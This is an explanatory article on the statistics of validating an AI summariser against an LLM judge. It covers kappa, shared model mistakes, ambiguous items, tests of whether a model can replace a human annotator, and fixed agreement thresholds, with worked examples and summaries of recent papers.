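Sensitivity and specificity describe the summariser only if the judge is right. Suppose 500 of 10,000 transcripts (5%) contain a refund promise and the summariser labels all of them correctly, both with and without promises. If the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.95, it correctly flags 475 of the 500 transcripts with a promise but also wrongly flags 475 of the 9,500 without one.

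The summariser and the judge disagree on 500 transcripts, and the summariser is right about all of them. Observed agreement is 0.95, expected agreement is 0.8645, and kappa is 0.0855 / 0.1355 = 0.63.

Balanced accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Half of the judge's 950 yeses are wrong, so the perfect summariser appears to have a sensitivity of 50% and a balanced accuracy of 0.75. J is 0.50, even lower than kappa.

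An analyst who knows the judge's error rates, perhaps because experts have checked a sample of its answers, can correct for them. If the two sides' mistakes are unrelated, then

p_o − p_e = 2 × prevalence × (1 − prevalence) × summariser's J × judge's J

The judge has a J of 0.90 and reports promises in 9.5% of transcripts, so the true prevalence is (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 5%. With these values, the equation gives the summariser a J of 1, which is correct.

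### When both make the same mistakes

If the summariser and the judge are similar models, both may mistake "I'll see what I can do" for a promise. The table compares three summarisers with the same judge.

| | Perfect summariser | As accurate as the judge, unrelated mistakes | Same mistakes as the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement with the judge | 95% | 90.5% | 100% |
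| Kappa with the judge | 0.63 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy, judge taken as correct | 0.75 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The summariser that copies all the judge's mistakes has a kappa of 1, although half of the promises it reports don't exist. An equally accurate summariser that shares more than about 37% of the judge's mistakes still has a higher kappa than the one that makes no mistakes.

Chance correction doesn't remove shared mistakes, because expected agreement is calculated as if the two sets of labels were statistically independent. Any agreement above that level raises kappa, whether it comes from correct readings or shared misreadings. Correcting for the judge's error rates fails here too. For the summariser that makes the same mistakes as the judge, it gives a J of 2.01, which the analyst could at least recognise as impossible. A weaker summariser that shared only some of the mistakes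 could get a plausible but inflated value. An expert who read only the transcripts on which the two sides disagree would miss the shared mistakes, because the two sides agree on those transcripts.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how far models make the same mistakes. They start from error consistency, a measure that Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people. It has the same formula as kappa but compares whether each side is right, not which answer it gives. Observed agreement is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement comes from their accuracies, a and b:

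a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

For the three summarisers in the table, error consistency with the judge is 0, 0 and 1, so it identifies the third as the one that shares the judge's mistakes. However, an analyst needs the correct labels to calculate it.

On questions with more than two options, error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. Goel and colleagues' own measure, called CAPA, doesn't. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its probabilities, averaged over the questions. If m and n are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and each question has k options, expected agreement is

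m × n + (1 − m) × (1 − n) / (k − 1)

The last term assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. In one of the paper's examples, two models both prefer option A on two questions, but the correct answers are A and B. Error consistency is 1, because both are right once and wrong once on the same questions. CAPA is only 0.21, because both models also give some probability to option B, so choices made at random according to their probabilities would match only 61% of the time. (The paper gives Cohen's kappa as 0, but it is undefined when both sides use only one label.)

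Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 others' answers to difficult exam questions, without showing them the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and it remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

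A judge from another company may still share the summariser's mistakes. When researchers compared 130 models, pairing only those from different developers, the more capable models made more similar mistakes. This is a correlation among models available by early 2025, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. Until somebody checks how often current models share mistakes when they summarise, a high kappa between two of them is weak evidence of accuracy.

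### Items with more than one defensible answer

Sometimes the summariser and the judge differ and neither is wrong. If an agent says "you should be able to get that refunded", two careful readers might disagree about whether that is a promise.

Suppose 20 of 100 calls clearly contain a promise, 60 clearly don't, and 20 could be read either way. The judge answers "yes" to all the unclear calls. A summariser that gets every clear call right but answers "no" to the unclear ones has a kappa of 0.55, although all its answers are defensible. A summariser that answers "yes" to the unclear calls but gets ten clear ones wrong, with five false "yes" answers and five false "no" answers, has a kappa of 0.79.

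In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) trace this problem to how researchers collect answers. Raters usually have to choose one option, but Guerdan and colleagues would let them select every option they consider reasonable. The selected options form a "response set", and the analyst can count a summariser's answer as correct if it is in the set. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single choices don't contain enough information to reconstruct these sets, even if raters never make mistakes, unless each possible set has its own option. A yes-or-no question would therefore need a third option for "could be either".

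In simulations, when raters had the option to accept both answers, one rating per item led to judge models as good as those chosen with three ratings per item on the original question. But if raters accept both answers for most items, almost any summariser will pass.

The researchers also compared five models as judges of toxic online comments. People had labelled the comments, but one category combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The data didn't show how often people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried values from 0% to 40%.

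Claude Sonnet 3.5 always came first when judges were ranked by agreement with the most common human label. But at 30%, it agreed with people on whether to remove a comment in only 55% of cases, compared with 84% for the best model. The paper's headline finding, that the usual method can lead to choosing a judge that performs 34% worse, comes from this gap. At 20% or below, however, Claude was the best choice, while Mistral Small came first on one of the measures based on response sets despite matching people's decisions in as few as 6% of cases. The case study shows how much the results depend on the unclear comments, but it doesn't show that response sets lead to better choices.

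### Testing whether a model can replace a person

If no answer key exists, an analyst can ask whether a model would fit in among the human judges as well as another person would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and, they suggest, 50 to 100 items that several of them have labelled:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the others.
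2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Test whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus a margin. The margin reflects the cost of human work and is 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

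Because of the margin, a model can pass even if it is slightly worse than the experts. If it does better than an expert on 15 of 100 transcripts, worse on 20 and equally well on 65, its figure is 0.80 and the expert's is 0.85. Subtracting the margin of 0.20 from the expert's figure gives 0.65. The model's figure is well above that, so it counts as beating that expert.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. One dataset, SummEval, contains experts' ratings of summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. No model passed on the combined ratings without examples, but two passed when given four examples. When they tested each quality separately, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. The models that failed for consistency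 are poor substitutes for an expert in finding invented claims.

The basic test doesn't correct for chance, and the wide margin makes this a serious weakness when one label is rare. Suppose three flawless experts label 100 transcripts, ten of which contain a promise. A model that always answers "no" does worse than each expert on only ten of the 100 transcripts, which is within the margin of 0.2, so it passes. The SummEval results also look odd, because Mistral's model had the lowest correlation with the experts, 0.12, but the highest average rate of doing at least as well as a person. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to uneven use of the ratings and offer a modified test for such data.

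*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) bases its version on Krippendorff's alpha instead. The test repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after. A model passes if the increase in disagreement, measured as 1 − alpha, is reliably no more than 10%. The model that always answers "no" fails because three flawless experts have an alpha of 1, so their disagreement is 0 and no increase is allowed. The test also works when different people label different items.

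With a standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, and with the best prompt for each model they passed in 95. Results varied more by dataset than by model. For SummEval, alpha among people was 0.60, so the mixed group had to stay reliably above 0.56. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.65, while a small Llama model lowered it to 0.28.

One dataset of images had an answer key. On it, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect mistakes the model shares with people. They also advise against using it when human alpha is below 0.2, because random answers began to pass in their simulations when alpha fell below 0.1.

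### Comparing with agreement between people

Kappa between two people on the same items is a useful comparison for the summariser's kappa, because the question and the prevalence are the same. If two careful readers reach only 0.40, the question may be unclear, and a low kappa for the summariser may be weak evidence about its summaries.

In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026) had four models label comments about software vulnerabilities in place of one of four human annotators. They compared each model's kappa with that of the person it replaced, because they think a model shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than a person. Raw accuracy was above 75% but fell to about half that after correction for chance, and they concluded that the models couldn't reliably replace a person. The human kappa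 may have been a strict standard, since it measured agreement between an annotator and a reviewer who had seen the annotator's labels.

However, a summariser can agree with a human judge more than human judges agree with each other. In the example with 5% prevalence, two judges with the same error rates and unrelated mistakes have a kappa of 0.45 with each other, but the perfect summariser has a kappa of 0.63 with either of them, because only one judge's mistakes affect that comparison. For phi, the highest value a summariser can reach without sharing the judges' mistakes is the square root of the judges' phi with each other, here √0.45 = 0.67. If two equally accurate judges had a phi of 0.80, the limit would be 0.89. A summariser that shares their mistakes can exceed this limit. Omar and colleagues' results also show that agreement between people isn't a limit, since alpha was higher with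 the model's label than without it in 49 of the 71 passes.

Researchers often compare a model with a majority vote or an agreed verdict, which isn't the same as comparing it with one person. Hida, Kaneko and colleagues (2026), in *DyMT-ESB*, had three people and a model label 125 chatbot responses as socially biased or not. Gwet's AC1 was 0.76 among the people and 0.70 between the model and the people's majority vote. The researchers regard these results as support for using the model.

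But a majority vote is usually more accurate than a single person. Suppose half the items are positive and three people are each right 90% of the time, making mistakes independently. Their kappa with one another is 0.64, but their majority vote is right 97% of the time. A model as accurate as each person would have a kappa of 0.76 with the majority, and a model that was right only 84% of the time would still match the people's 0.64. Hida and colleagues' model is therefore probably further behind the people than its kappa of 0.70 against their 0.76 suggests. Comparing the model with each person separately would be fairer.

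### Fixed thresholds

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect".

Readers can easily mistake these words for a judgement of quality. The perfect summariser has "substantial" agreement with its fallible judge at 5% prevalence. With the same judge, agreement would be "almost perfect" at 50% prevalence, where kappa is 0.90, and only "fair" at 1%, where kappa is 0.26. The summariser that shares all the judge's mistakes always has "almost perfect" agreement.

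The boundaries also suggest more precision than most samples allow. The confidence interval for the refund summariser's kappa, 0.44 to 0.71, covers much of both "moderate" and "substantial". *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, the study of chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, describes the same kappa of 0.80 between two human raters as "almost perfect" in one place and "substantial" in another. A single label can hide large differences between questions. In that study, the majority vote of three models had a "substantial" kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus overall, but the kappa was 0.97 for whether a chatbot failed to suggest professional help and 0.34 for whether it embellished a user's delusion, which is arguably just as dangerous.

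A company can set a more meaningful threshold by working out what kappa an acceptable summariser would have with its judge. Suppose the company can tolerate a summariser that misses 10% of promises and wrongly reports one in 1% of the other transcripts. With 5% prevalence and the judge described above, that summariser would have a kappa of 0.55 if its mistakes were unrelated to the judge's, so a rule that required "substantial" agreement would reject it.
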